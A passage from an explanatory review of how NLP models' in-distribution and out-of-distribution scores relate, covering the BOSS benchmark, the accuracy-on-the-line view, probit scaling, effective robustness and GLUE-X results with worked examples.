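# Patterns of correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance across NLP tasks

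## Comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar test data

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. Most current systems start as pretrained language models, which are neural networks already trained on a very large body of text, typically to predict missing or upcoming words. Researchers then adapt such a model to one task, such as deciding whether a product review is favourable, by training it further on labelled examples of that task, which is called fine-tuning. To measure how well this worked, they score the model on examples they kept out of the training data.

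Those held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, and the model's score on them is its in-distribution (ID) performance. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is its score, without further training, on data from a different source. "Distribution" here refers to the process that generates the data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD data as inputs that follow a different probability distribution from the training inputs. Nobody can write these distributions down for real text, so in practice "out of distribution" means "from another dataset".

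A dataset pair consists of one training dataset and one OOD test set, written here in the form "Amazon to SemEval". That pair comes from BOSS, a benchmark that Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model, on 30,000 Amazon product reviews, counting one-star reviews as negative, three-star reviews as neutral and five-star reviews as positive. The model correctly labelled 90.94 percent of held-out Amazon reviews and 49.90 percent of the tweets in SemEval, which uses the same three labels. Random guessing among three equally common labels would give about 33 percent. The tweets are on average little more than a third as long as the reviews, and Li and colleagues note that tweets rely more on emotion to express opinions than movie reviews do.

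### Five tasks and two kinds of score

The evidence on ID and OOD performance in language comes mostly from five tasks.

Sentiment analysis identifies the attitude a text expresses. For example, "The zip broke on the first day" is negative. Toxicity detection labels comments as toxic, such as "people like you are too stupid to vote", or non-toxic, such as "I disagree with the mayor".

In named-entity recognition, the model finds the names in a sentence and gives each one a type. In "Marie Curie worked in Paris", it should mark "Marie Curie" as a person and "Paris" as a location. The main training set, from *Few-NERD* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2021), contains 188,238 Wikipedia sentences with eight broad entity types and 66 finer ones.

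In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the standard training set, MultiNLI or MNLI. Crowdworkers were given a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In one example, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The correct label is neutral because the premise does not give the reason for the diet.

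In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question and must pick out the stretch of the passage that answers the question. One example in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) pairs a passage on meteorology with a question about what causes precipitation to fall, to which the answer is "gravity".

For sentiment, toxicity and NLI, the usual score is accuracy, the percentage of examples the model labels correctly. Researchers use F1 for entity recognition because most words aren't part of a name, so a model that marked nothing would still be right about most of them. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a text contains ten names and a model marks eight stretches of text, seven of them correctly, its precision is 7/8, its recall is 7/10, and its F1 is 2 × 0.875 × 0.7 / (0.875 + 0.7), or about 0.78. Micro F1 pools the counts over all entity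 types before calculating the score. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for each type, which gives a rare type as much weight as a common one.

Question answering uses a different F1, based on the words that the predicted and reference answers share. If the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the model picks "movement of the monsoon trough", then, ignoring "the", two of the model's four words are correct and it includes both reference words, for an F1 of 0.67. Rajpurkar and colleagues take the highest F1 among the reference answers to each question and average over questions. Yuan and colleagues still label the question-answering axes of their plots "Micro F1", but a score of 60 on question answering does not measure the same thing as a 60 on entity recognition.

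Research on this subject often uses the BOSS pairs. The table lists them with the scores that Yuan and colleagues obtained from one fine-tuned model per task, which was DeBERTa for entity recognition and T5 for the other tasks. Scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the last two.

| Task | Training dataset and ID score | OOD test sets and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (product reviews) 90.9 | DynaSent (adversarial sentences) 47.4; SemEval (tweets) 49.9; SST (movie reviews) 75.2 |
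| Toxicity | Civil Comments (online comments) 87.2 | AdvCivil (altered comments) 57.5; Implicit Hate (tweets) 63.8; ToxiGen (GPT-3 text) 68.8 |
| NLI | MNLI (ten genres) 89.4 | ANLI (adversarial) 36.2; ContractNLI (contracts) 37.1; WANLI (GPT-3 text) 63.3 |
| Named entities | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) 79.9 | CoNLL (news) 69.1; E-NER (legal text) 48.0; WNUT (social media) 45.5 |
| Question answering | SQuAD (Wikipedia) 93.1 | AdversarialQA (adversarial) 51.2; NewsQA (CNN articles) 63.8; SearchQA (quiz questions) 37.5 |

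An "adversarial" test set contains examples designed to make an existing model fail. For AdvCivil, Yuan and colleagues inserted typos and distracting sentences into real comments. They also preferred OOD sets on which the fine-tuned model did badly, so these gaps are wider than they would be for arbitrarily chosen datasets. For instance, they did not use the IMDb movie reviews, on which the Amazon-trained model scored 92.7 with only two labels.

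### Building and reading an ID-OOD plot

Testing one model on a pair of ID and OOD test sets shows how much its score drops, but researchers need many models to learn how the two scores vary together. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers train a collection of models on the same ID dataset, varying their design, training and random starting points. They score each model on both test sets and draw a scatter plot with one point per model, with ID score on the horizontal axis and OOD score on the vertical.

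The comparison needs both good and bad models, because otherwise the points bunch together and show no trend. Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the pretrained model (small, base or large), the number of labelled training examples, the length of training, and the share of the network that fine-tuning could alter. To vary training length, they scored each model at every tenth of the first pass through the data and after each later pass. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, fine-tuned models on subsets of different sizes, chose the best training settings separately for each size, and interpolated between the results to get a curve for each model. A point on such a plot therefore often represents a partly trained model or one trained on very few examples. A single training run can produce many points, so a hundred points do not represent a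 hundred independent models.

The diagonal marks where OOD score equals ID score. A model below it does worse on the unfamiliar data, and the vertical distance to the diagonal is the size of the loss. If the points look straight, researchers fit a line, OOD = intercept + slope × ID, usually by least squares. The slope is the OOD gain that goes with each additional point of ID score, and the intercept sets the height of the line. With an intercept of 5 and a slope of 0.6, a model with an ID score of 50 should get 35 on the OOD set, and one with an ID score of 90 should get 59. The better model scores higher on both tests but loses 31 points between them, while the weaker one loses 15. The rising lines in BOSS also have slopes below 1. On Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, the line begins above the diagonal and crosses it, so the weakest models do better on the OOD comments than on the ID ones.

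Two numbers summarise how closely the points follow a line. Pearson's correlation, r, is the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 to 1 (a perfect rising line). R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the fitted line accounts for, and for a least-squares line with one predictor it equals r squared. Neither number is enough to determine the shape of the relationship. In a symmetrical V, the falling half cancels the rising half and r is near 0, although the ID score predicts the OOD score very well. Points along a horizontal line also give an R² near 0, because there is no variation for the line to account for. A curve that rises and then levels off can have a fairly high r.

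### The probit scale and effective robustness

Percentages are awkward to plot because they stop at 0 and 100. Any sloped line eventually reaches one of these limits, and a rise from 98 to 99 percent, which halves the errors, takes up the same space as a rise from 50 to 51. Many researchers therefore plot accuracies on the probit scale, which applies the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function to each accuracy. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. The scale stretches the ends, so moving from 90 to 95 percent covers 0.36 units, while moving from 50 to 60 covers 0.25. Miller and colleagues found that their linear trends were considerably more precise on this scale. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), has much the same effect. Yuan and colleagues plotted plain percentages. A straight line on one scale is generally a curve on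 the other, so the choice of scale affects whether a trend looks linear.

A line also supplies a standard of comparison. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, imagined two models, one with 80 percent ID and 75 percent OOD accuracy, the other with 90 and 76. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, but it is also the better model on familiar data, and some of its OOD accuracy comes from that alone. Their remedy was effective robustness, the amount by which a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what the trend line predicts from its ID accuracy:

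effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Here β is the trend fitted to ordinary models, meaning those not specially trained for robustness. Suppose that on the probit scale this trend is OOD = ID − 0.5. For the model with 80 percent ID accuracy, it predicts 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34, or about 63 percent OOD accuracy. The model scored 75 percent OOD, so its effective robustness is about +12 points. For the model with 90 percent ID accuracy, the trend predicts 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78, or about 78 percent. That model scored 76 percent OOD, so its effective robustness is about −2 points.

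A model with high effective robustness is not necessarily useful, because a change in training can lift it above the line while lowering both of its scores. Taori and colleagues found this with image classifiers trained to withstand small deliberate distortions. On a test built from video frames, these classifiers averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but those based on ResNet-50, a common network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network with ordinary training.

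The measure also depends on having a sensible baseline trend. Taori and colleagues allow β to take other forms when needed, but if the points form a V or a cloud, the result depends heavily on which baseline is fitted. Liu and colleagues avoid choosing a formula by using interpolated curves to compare models at equal ID performance. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) also controls for ID performance when comparing scores on several OOD sets, regressing it out before correlating the residuals.

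### The shapes and why they matter

Six shapes come up repeatedly.

- On a *rising line*, OOD performance goes up in step with ID performance. This is the pattern that Miller and colleagues found across many image-classification datasets, and Type I in the BOSS classification.
- In a *slow-then-fast rise* (BOSS's Type II), OOD performance creeps up until a turning point, after which small ID gains bring large OOD gains.
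- *Levelling off*, or saturating, is the opposite bend: OOD performance rises with ID performance and then stops while ID performance continues to improve.
- In a *flat trend* OOD performance barely changes at all. Liu and colleagues report a case of this when they fine-tuned BERT models of increasing size on SST-2, which consists of single sentences, and tested them on IMDb reviews, which are whole paragraphs. The larger models did better on the sentences and no better on the paragraphs.
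- In a *V shape* (Type III) OOD performance falls as ID performance improves, reaches a low point and then climbs.
- In an *inverse correlation* it falls throughout, and the models with the highest ID scores have the lowest OOD scores.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) also lists plots that fit none of these patterns. Some show a vertical line, where models with nearly the same ID score differ widely on the OOD data, and others show no visible trend.

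The shape of the plot determines whether ID scores can guide the choice of a model for new data. Suppose a company wants to sort tweets by sentiment and has a dozen candidate models, but its only labelled data are product reviews. If the plot of tweet scores against review scores is a rising line, the company can take the model with the best review score. If the plot levels off, that model is still a safe choice, though its last few points of review accuracy add little on tweets. If the plot is flat, review scores are no help, and the cheapest model will do as well as any. If it is V-shaped, whether review scores help depends on whether the candidates have passed the turning point. If the correlation is inverse, the best model on reviews is the worst one for tweets. Teney and colleagues point out that such a trade-off affects research too, because a study that selects models by ID performance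 will necessarily miss the ones with the best OOD performance.

A straight line also allows numerical predictions. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that anyone who knows the slope, the intercept and a model's ID score can work out its likely OOD score. But fitting the line requires testing at least a few models on labelled OOD data. The company with no labelled tweets cannot do this, so it has to use a line fitted to a similar pair of datasets or assume one.

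## The view that a straight line is the normal case

If out-of-distribution performance usually rises in a straight line with in-distribution performance, a company that has to assume some shape for its plot could reasonably assume a rising line. Miller and colleagues make the best case that it does. Their most precise claim concerns models trained by empirical risk minimisation, the usual method, which minimises a model's average error on the training examples. They conjecture that, for all such models, a single line on the probit scale predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 from accuracy on CIFAR-10 to within one percentage point. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1 is a test set that other researchers later collected in nearly the same way. If the conjecture is right, a better network design or a larger training set improves accuracy on the new photographs only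 by improving it on the old ones.

They do not claim this for every shift. But their work has led to a general view that researchers should expect a line under a new, naturally occurring shift, and that a shift without one will turn out to be unusually severe or artificial.

### The evidence from images

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many on models saved partway through training. The models ranged from large neural networks to older methods such as logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the training pictures most like it. The table shows how well the probit line fits for most of their dataset pairs.

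| Training data | What differs in the OOD test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, same procedure (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another collection (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial change of brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet (large photograph collection) | New photographs, same procedure (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
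| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | Later years, worst-scoring world region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | Other textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife cameras) | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

These lines lie off the diagonal. A standard ResNet loses 8 to 9 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, even though the second set imitates the first. Existing theory bounded the gap between a model's two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions, so it could predict OOD accuracy only where it was close to ID accuracy. But Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies that were highly predictable and well below the ID ones.

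Three experiments on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 tested what might move a model off the line. The first varied model size, regularisation and optimisation settings, the second tested networks after every pass through the data, and the third trained on random subsets of between 1 and 80 percent of the training set. Each change moved models along the line without shifting it, with an R² of 0.99 in all three cases. The same held for four other pairs.

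Pretrained models did not always follow the same line as networks trained from scratch. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images scored higher both in and out of distribution and stayed on the line. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning also fell off the line, closer to the diagonal. These results are the image evidence most relevant to text, since nearly all current language models are pretrained.

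The line remains the standard baseline in image research. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which learn what the inputs of each class look like and then pick the class that fits a new input best. On the satellite images and on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, the generative classifiers did better both in and out of distribution but lay on the same line as the ordinary ones. On the other benchmarks, they lay above it.

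Miller and colleagues also report cases where the linear trend fails. In Camelyon17-WILDS, models classify whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the OOD patches come from a hospital absent from the training set. Models with 95 percent ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding isotropic Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images gave a probit R² of only 0.44.

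### Why a line might appear at all

Miller and colleagues describe a toy problem in which the line is a theorem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, centred on μ for positive examples and on −μ for negative ones, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum θ·x and answers with its sign. Scaling θ to length 1 changes none of its answers. For a positive example the sum then has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ, so it comes out positive with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probit scale undoes Φ:

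probit(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / σ

Now shift the data. The centre moves from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier, and the second is scatter around that line. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the scatter shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1, and their linear classifiers fell on the predicted line with slope 0.7. A classifier with 90 percent ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28, so its probit value on the shifted data should be 0.90, which is about 82 percent accuracy. Nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line, although the theorem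 does not cover them.

The toy problem also shows how a line can break. The argument needs Δ to be independent of θ. An adversary who picks the shift after looking at the models destroys that independence, and pretraining data that contain information about the shift might too. Changing the covariance, which describes how the data vary in each direction, can also break the line. Suppose the ID data vary a lot in some directions and little in others, with covariance Σ. A classifier's probit ID accuracy is then θ·μ divided by the square root of θᵀΣθ. Noise of equal strength in all directions adds the same amount to θᵀΣθ for every classifier of length 1. This barely changes the accuracy of a classifier whose θᵀΣθ was already large, but it greatly lowers the accuracy of one that relied on directions in which the data vary little, so two such classifiers with equal ID accuracy end up with very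 different OOD accuracy. If the noise instead has the same covariance as the data, every classifier's probit accuracy shrinks by the same factor and the line remains.

Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. When they replaced the equal-strength noise with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence for the theory, because the prediction could easily have failed. The theory is still incomplete, though. Its line always passes through the point where both accuracies are 50 percent, whereas the conjecture for real data needs an offset as well as a slope. Miller and colleagues also say that a fuller theory would explain why fog gives a line and plain noise does not.

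Another explanation is based on which examples models get right and doesn't use Gaussians. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) contains a simple version, in which both test sets mix easy and hard examples, but in different proportions. If accuracy on the hard examples is a linear function of accuracy on the easy ones, the overall accuracies on the two test sets are also linearly related.

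Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, replace the two groups with something they can measure. If three models have ID accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent, and each better model gets right everything the weaker ones do, the test examples fall into four bands: 60 percent that all three models solve, 10 percent that the middle model adds, 10 percent that the best model adds, and 20 percent that no model solves. The OOD gain from one model to the next is the share of the OOD data that falls in the corresponding band. The three points therefore lie on a line only if the two 10-percent bands stay equal in size, for example if both shrink to 8 percent. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, the first band falls to 50 percent, the second grows to 40 and the third vanishes, so the OOD accuracies are 50, 90 and 90, and the plot rises and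 then levels off.

The explanation requires that models err on similar examples and that the patterns of right and wrong answers have similar probabilities under both distributions. Mania and Sra checked both conditions for 66 ImageNet models. For each pair of models, they computed how often the weaker one was right while the stronger one was wrong. This rate was always under 9 percent, and under 5 percent in 76 percent of pairs. If two models with accuracies of 60 and 70 percent made their errors independently, the rate would be 18 percent. They then took every group of three models and every pattern of answers except all right and all wrong, which makes 274,560 events. The probability of each event on ImageNet-V2 was between 0.69 and 1.38 times its probability on ImageNet, give or take less than one percentage point.

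Neither condition is enough alone. With a shift of this size but independent errors, Mania and Sra construct models whose ID accuracies are 60, 70 and 80 percent and whose OOD accuracies are 64.6, 57.3 and 82.6 percent. The middle model misses the line between the other two by 16 points. If each better model solves everything the weaker ones solve, the middle model can miss the line by at most 5.5 points under the same shift.

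The models follow a line more closely than that bound requires. Predictions from the probit line for ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 are never off by more than about one point, so something beyond the two conditions keeps the models this close to it. For CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, some events are nearly three times as probable under the new distribution. Mania and Sra say this makes the guarantee poor, yet that plot is one of the straightest known. They also found that two straight pieces fit the ImageNet models about as well as one probit line (R² of 0.997 against 0.998). They do not explain why models err on the same examples.

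### The evidence from text

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of this view. It repeated the procedure used to create SQuAD, changing only the source of the passages, to build four test sets from new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. It then evaluated more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on all four.

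| New test set | Slope (F1) | R² | Average drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 | 3.8 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 | 14.0 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 | 17.4 |

Moving to the probit scale raised the R² for Amazon from 0.89 to 0.94. A slope above 1 means weaker models lose more. An early model, AllenNLP BiDAF, scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon, while one of the best, XLNet-123, scored 94.9 and 85.7. The top model on SQuAD, a version of XLNet, was a conspicuous outlier, losing nearly 10 points on the New York Times articles, where similar models lost few. Some models trained on several question-answering datasets also scored well above the line on Reddit and Amazon.

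*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) later widened the range of question answering models, evaluating over 350 of them on 16 datasets. It concluded that in many cases ID performance alone determines OOD performance. Models that answered from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that language models pretrained on different bodies of text fall on the same line after fine-tuning, in both question answering and text classification. Image models pretrained on different collections often fall on different lines.

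*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest of the early tests on text. It keeps the training data for eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, and adds 15 OOD test sets. For example, a model fine-tuned on SST-2 is tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. The other tasks cover inference, paraphrase, similarity of meaning and grammatical acceptability. The team fine-tuned 19 pretrained models, chose the settings for each by its ID score, and ran the best version on the OOD sets. Each model therefore contributes one fully trained point per task, whereas the plots in BOSS include many partly trained models. The 19 models range from ALBERT-base, with 12 million parameters, to GPT2-large, with 774 million. Like the SQuAD leaderboard models, they are now of historical interest.

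All 19 models did worse on the OOD sets, losing an average of 20.05 percent of their ID score. The best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.18 on the ID tests and 74.62 on the OOD ones, a loss of 14.56 points, or 16.33 percent. Nearly a third of that loss comes from the grammar task, where its score fell from 74.33 to 37.85. That task uses Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is not comparable with accuracy. Human annotators, who saw a few ID examples before labelling 1,000 examples from each OOD set, scored 87.10 on the ID tests and 80.14 on the OOD ones.

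Yang and colleagues conclude that ID and OOD performance are linearly correlated in most cases, with the two paraphrase tasks as the main exceptions. In their published results, the Pearson correlation between the 19 models' average ID and average OOD scores is about 0.96.

Natural language inference makes a good worked example. The following figures are calculated from Yang and colleagues' tables, using raw percentages. Across the 19 models the mean accuracy is 85.92 on MNLI and 73.66 on the OOD sets. For each model, take the distance of its ID score from the ID mean and the distance of its OOD score from the OOD mean. The products of the two distances sum to 115.0, the squared ID distances to 115.8 and the squared OOD distances to 118.8. Then

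slope = 115.0 / 115.8 = 0.993

r = 115.0 / √(115.8 × 118.8) = 0.98

intercept = 73.66 − 0.993 × 85.92 = −11.66

For XLNet-large, the line predicts a score of 0.993 × 89.50 − 11.66 = 77.21, and the actual score was 77.59. The table lists predicted and actual scores for four other models.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | OOD accuracy | Line gives | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-large | 89.50 | 77.59 | 77.21 | +0.38 |
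| RoBERTa-base | 87.43 | 74.21 | 75.16 | −0.95 |
| BERT-large | 85.69 | 73.33 | 73.43 | −0.10 |
| GPT-2 | 82.63 | 69.67 | 70.39 | −0.72 |
| ELECTRA-small | 81.93 | 70.57 | 69.70 | +0.87 |

Across the 19 models, regardless of design or size, a model that scores one point higher on MNLI scores about one point higher on the OOD data, and OOD accuracy stays roughly 12 points below ID accuracy. A typical model is half a point off the fitted line, and RoBERTa-base is the farthest from it. The fit is too coarse to reliably rank models with similar scores. For example, ELECTRA-small has the lowest MNLI accuracy but still beats GPT-2 on the OOD data.

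This is about as close to a straight line as results on text get, but it is a fairly easy test. The ID scores span less than eight points, and a mild curve looks straight over so short a range. The OOD score also pools three test sets (SNLI, SICK and the "mismatched" part of MNLI), and the last comes from the same project as the training data and differs only in genre. The pooled scores could look linear even if the relationship is curved for one of the three.

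### What the view makes of exceptions

People who expect a line have two main replies to plots that lack one: the shift was too large, or it was deliberately built to be difficult. On the first, Mania and Sra's result guarantees a line only while the two distributions stay close, so it does not rule out a bend or a reversal under larger shifts. On the second, Miller and colleagues point out that adversarial distortions of images never followed a line, because ordinary training gives almost no protection against them while several special methods give some. This is the case in the toy problem where the shift depends on the models, and adversarial test sets such as ANLI also fit it. Since Yuan and colleagues favoured hard OOD sets, a defender of the line can also fairly say that BOSS contains more exceptions than an arbitrary sample of datasets would. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy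 on the wrong line*, call the line widely observed but also find that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can turn it into a negative correlation.

Camelyon17 is the hardest case for this defence because nobody designed it to fool a model. Its patches differ mainly in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue, and some models still reach 95 percent accuracy on the new hospital. Miller and colleagues hypothesise that its OOD accuracies are spread out because many patches from the same slides are near-copies, which makes the test set effectively much smaller. In a simulation with CIFAR-10 pictures, near-copies in the test set did increase the spread of OOD accuracies, but this does not establish the cause for Camelyon17.

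The claim that lines hold except under severe shifts can also become circular. If the only sign of a severe shift is that the line fails, no result could contradict the claim. Mania and Sra's notion of closeness avoids this, because anyone can measure it. But measuring it takes labelled OOD data and a set of scored models, and with those one can plot the results and see whether the line holds.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) predicts OOD accuracy without labels, from how often pairs of models give the same answer. When models' ID and OOD accuracies fall on a line, their ID and OOD agreement rates fall on a line with the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies do not fall on a line, as on Camelyon17, the agreement rates do not either. On CIFAR-10.1, the predictions were off by 1.11 points on average.

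For fine-tuned language models, how well this works depends on how the models differ from one another. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* fine-tuned GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M many times. The accuracy and agreement lines matched when each run started from a different random final layer. When the runs differed only in the order or selection of training examples, the models agreed with one another too much on the OOD data, and the agreement line was too close to the diagonal. With random final layers, the predicted scores were off by 3.5 percent on Reddit questions and 11.7 percent on SNLI. With reordered data, the errors were 9.6 and 15.4 percent. The company with a dozen sentiment models and a pile of unlabelled tweets could therefore test its assumption of a line before relying on it, provided its models differ enough from one another.

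## The view that each task has its own shape

A rival view is that the task determines the shape, so plots for natural language inference should form a V and plots for question answering should rise slowly and then faster, whichever datasets are used. Most of the evidence comes from BOSS. Yuan and colleagues trained many models on one dataset for each of five tasks, plotted the results for each of 15 OOD test sets, and sorted the plots into three types and one exception. They suggest that these types could help researchers predict OOD performance as ID performance improves.

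Yuan and colleagues presented the work in December 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The abstract has the same three types, five tasks and 20 datasets as their June 2023 preprint. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists BOSS as a notable attempt to make OOD tests harder and broader.

### Choosing the datasets

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier tests mostly used shifts too mild to measure robustness. They criticise GLUE-X, the source of the nearly straight line for 19 models on language inference, for choosing datasets by popularity. Their code repository, *ood nlp*, opens with three principles: the ID dataset should teach a model enough to handle the task, the datasets within a task should come from diverse distributions, and the shifts should be challenging. They put these principles into practice through four rules.

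- The ID dataset should be large and varied.
- Each text source, such as movie reviews or tweets, should supply only one dataset per task.
- The OOD datasets should not resemble the ID dataset closely in meaning. To check this, the team used SimCSE, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
- Of the candidates that remain, the benchmark should take those on which a model fine-tuned on the ID dataset loses the most.

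The candidate datasets for sentiment were Amazon, DSC, DynaSent, IMDb, SemEval, SST and Yelp. Amazon became the training set because it is very large and covers 29 kinds of product. The team first cut the biggest product categories to 20,000 reviews each to keep books or electronics from dominating, then drew equal numbers of training reviews for each label.

DSC can't serve as an OOD set because it also consists of Amazon product reviews. The team also dropped Yelp because, like Amazon, it is a collection of customer reviews with star ratings. IMDb and SST are both collections of movie reviews, so only one could stay, and the team kept SST because the Amazon-trained model did much worse on it than on IMDb. That leaves DynaSent, SemEval and SST. To give SST the same three labels as Amazon, the team split its sentiment scores, which run from 0 to 1, into five equal bins and discarded the second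 and fourth.

Toxicity detection had no adversarial dataset, so the team made AdvCivil by altering Civil Comments. Three annotators removed comments whose meaning or label the alterations had spoiled, leaving 823. The last candidate dataset the team excluded was Hate Speech, a set of posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, because the model still scored 80.4 on it.

The team did not apply the rules evenly. They dropped SNLI, a set of inference examples based on image captions, for resembling MNLI, but kept WANLI, which resembles MNLI more, because its makers had started from MNLI. They made similar allowances for AdvCivil and AdversarialQA. In entity recognition, they excluded CrossNER because its sentences come from Wikipedia, as Few-NERD's do. They say the performance drop on CrossNER also supports excluding it, but the model scored 66.6 on CrossNER and 69.1 on CoNLL, which they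 kept.

These rules matter for the dispute with the straight-line view because they removed several of the test sets on which other researchers had found lines. BOSS's candidates included the four new SQuAD test sets that Miller, Krauth and colleagues built, listed as SQuAD Shifts. The model scored 89.0 on them, against 93.1 on SQuAD itself, and the team discarded them as the least challenging shift. For inference, GLUE-X pooled SNLI, SICK and the mismatched part of MNLI. BOSS excludes SNLI and mismatched MNLI as too similar to the training data, and SICK was never a candidate. The two benchmarks therefore share no inference test set, and the findings from each could be correct for its own test sets.

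### Producing models of different quality

The team fine-tuned small, base and large versions of T5 and, for entity recognition, of DeBERTa. T5 reads a task as text and writes its answer as text, so it needs a prompt, such as "All in all, the sentiment was" followed by a blank. No standard prompt existed for marking names in a sentence, so the team used DeBERTa, which labels each word directly.

They then varied three other things, one of which was the number of training examples. For sentiment, toxicity and inference, they drew K examples of each label at random, and for question answering they drew K questions. For entity recognition, they drew sentences until every entity type appeared between K and 2K times. They repeated the draw five times for each value of K so that no point depended on a single sample.

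Another factor was training time. A run of five passes through the data gives 15 points, ten of them from before the first pass ends.

The last was the number of parameters that training could change. In most tasks they froze the pretrained network and trained only adapters, small extra modules inserted between its layers. In question answering, changing the adapters' size made no difference, because T5 scored high on SQuAD even with tiny ones. The team therefore switched to soft prompts, which are trainable lists of numbers placed in front of the input. As a result, the question-answering plots contain a kind of weak model that the other plots lack.

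In the main text of the benchmark's description, the scores of the ordinary fine-tuned models are listed as coming from the base versions of T5 and DeBERTa, but in the captions of several tables the same scores are listed as coming from the large versions. This inconsistency does not affect the shapes, since every plot contains all three sizes.

### The three types

Type I is a rising straight line. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to task knowledge that a model learns from the training data and can apply to other data.

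Type II is the pattern that rises slowly and then quickly, which the team fits with two straight lines. Their explanation is that models first learn spurious cues, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, and only later learn the task itself.

Suppose OOD F1 rises from 10 to 20 as ID F1 goes from 0 to 80, and then from 20 to 35 as ID F1 goes from 80 to 90. The slope is 0.125 below an ID F1 of 80 and 1.5 above it. A researcher who tested only models below 80 and extended the line through their scores would predict an OOD F1 of about 21 for the best model, which actually gets 35.

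Levelling off is the opposite bend. There, a line drawn through the weaker models would predict too much for the best one.

In Type III, out-of-distribution performance falls and then rises as in-distribution performance improves, forming a V. The team attributes this to a "distractor task", such as noticing how many words the premise and hypothesis share, which mid-level models learn well and stronger models learn to ignore.

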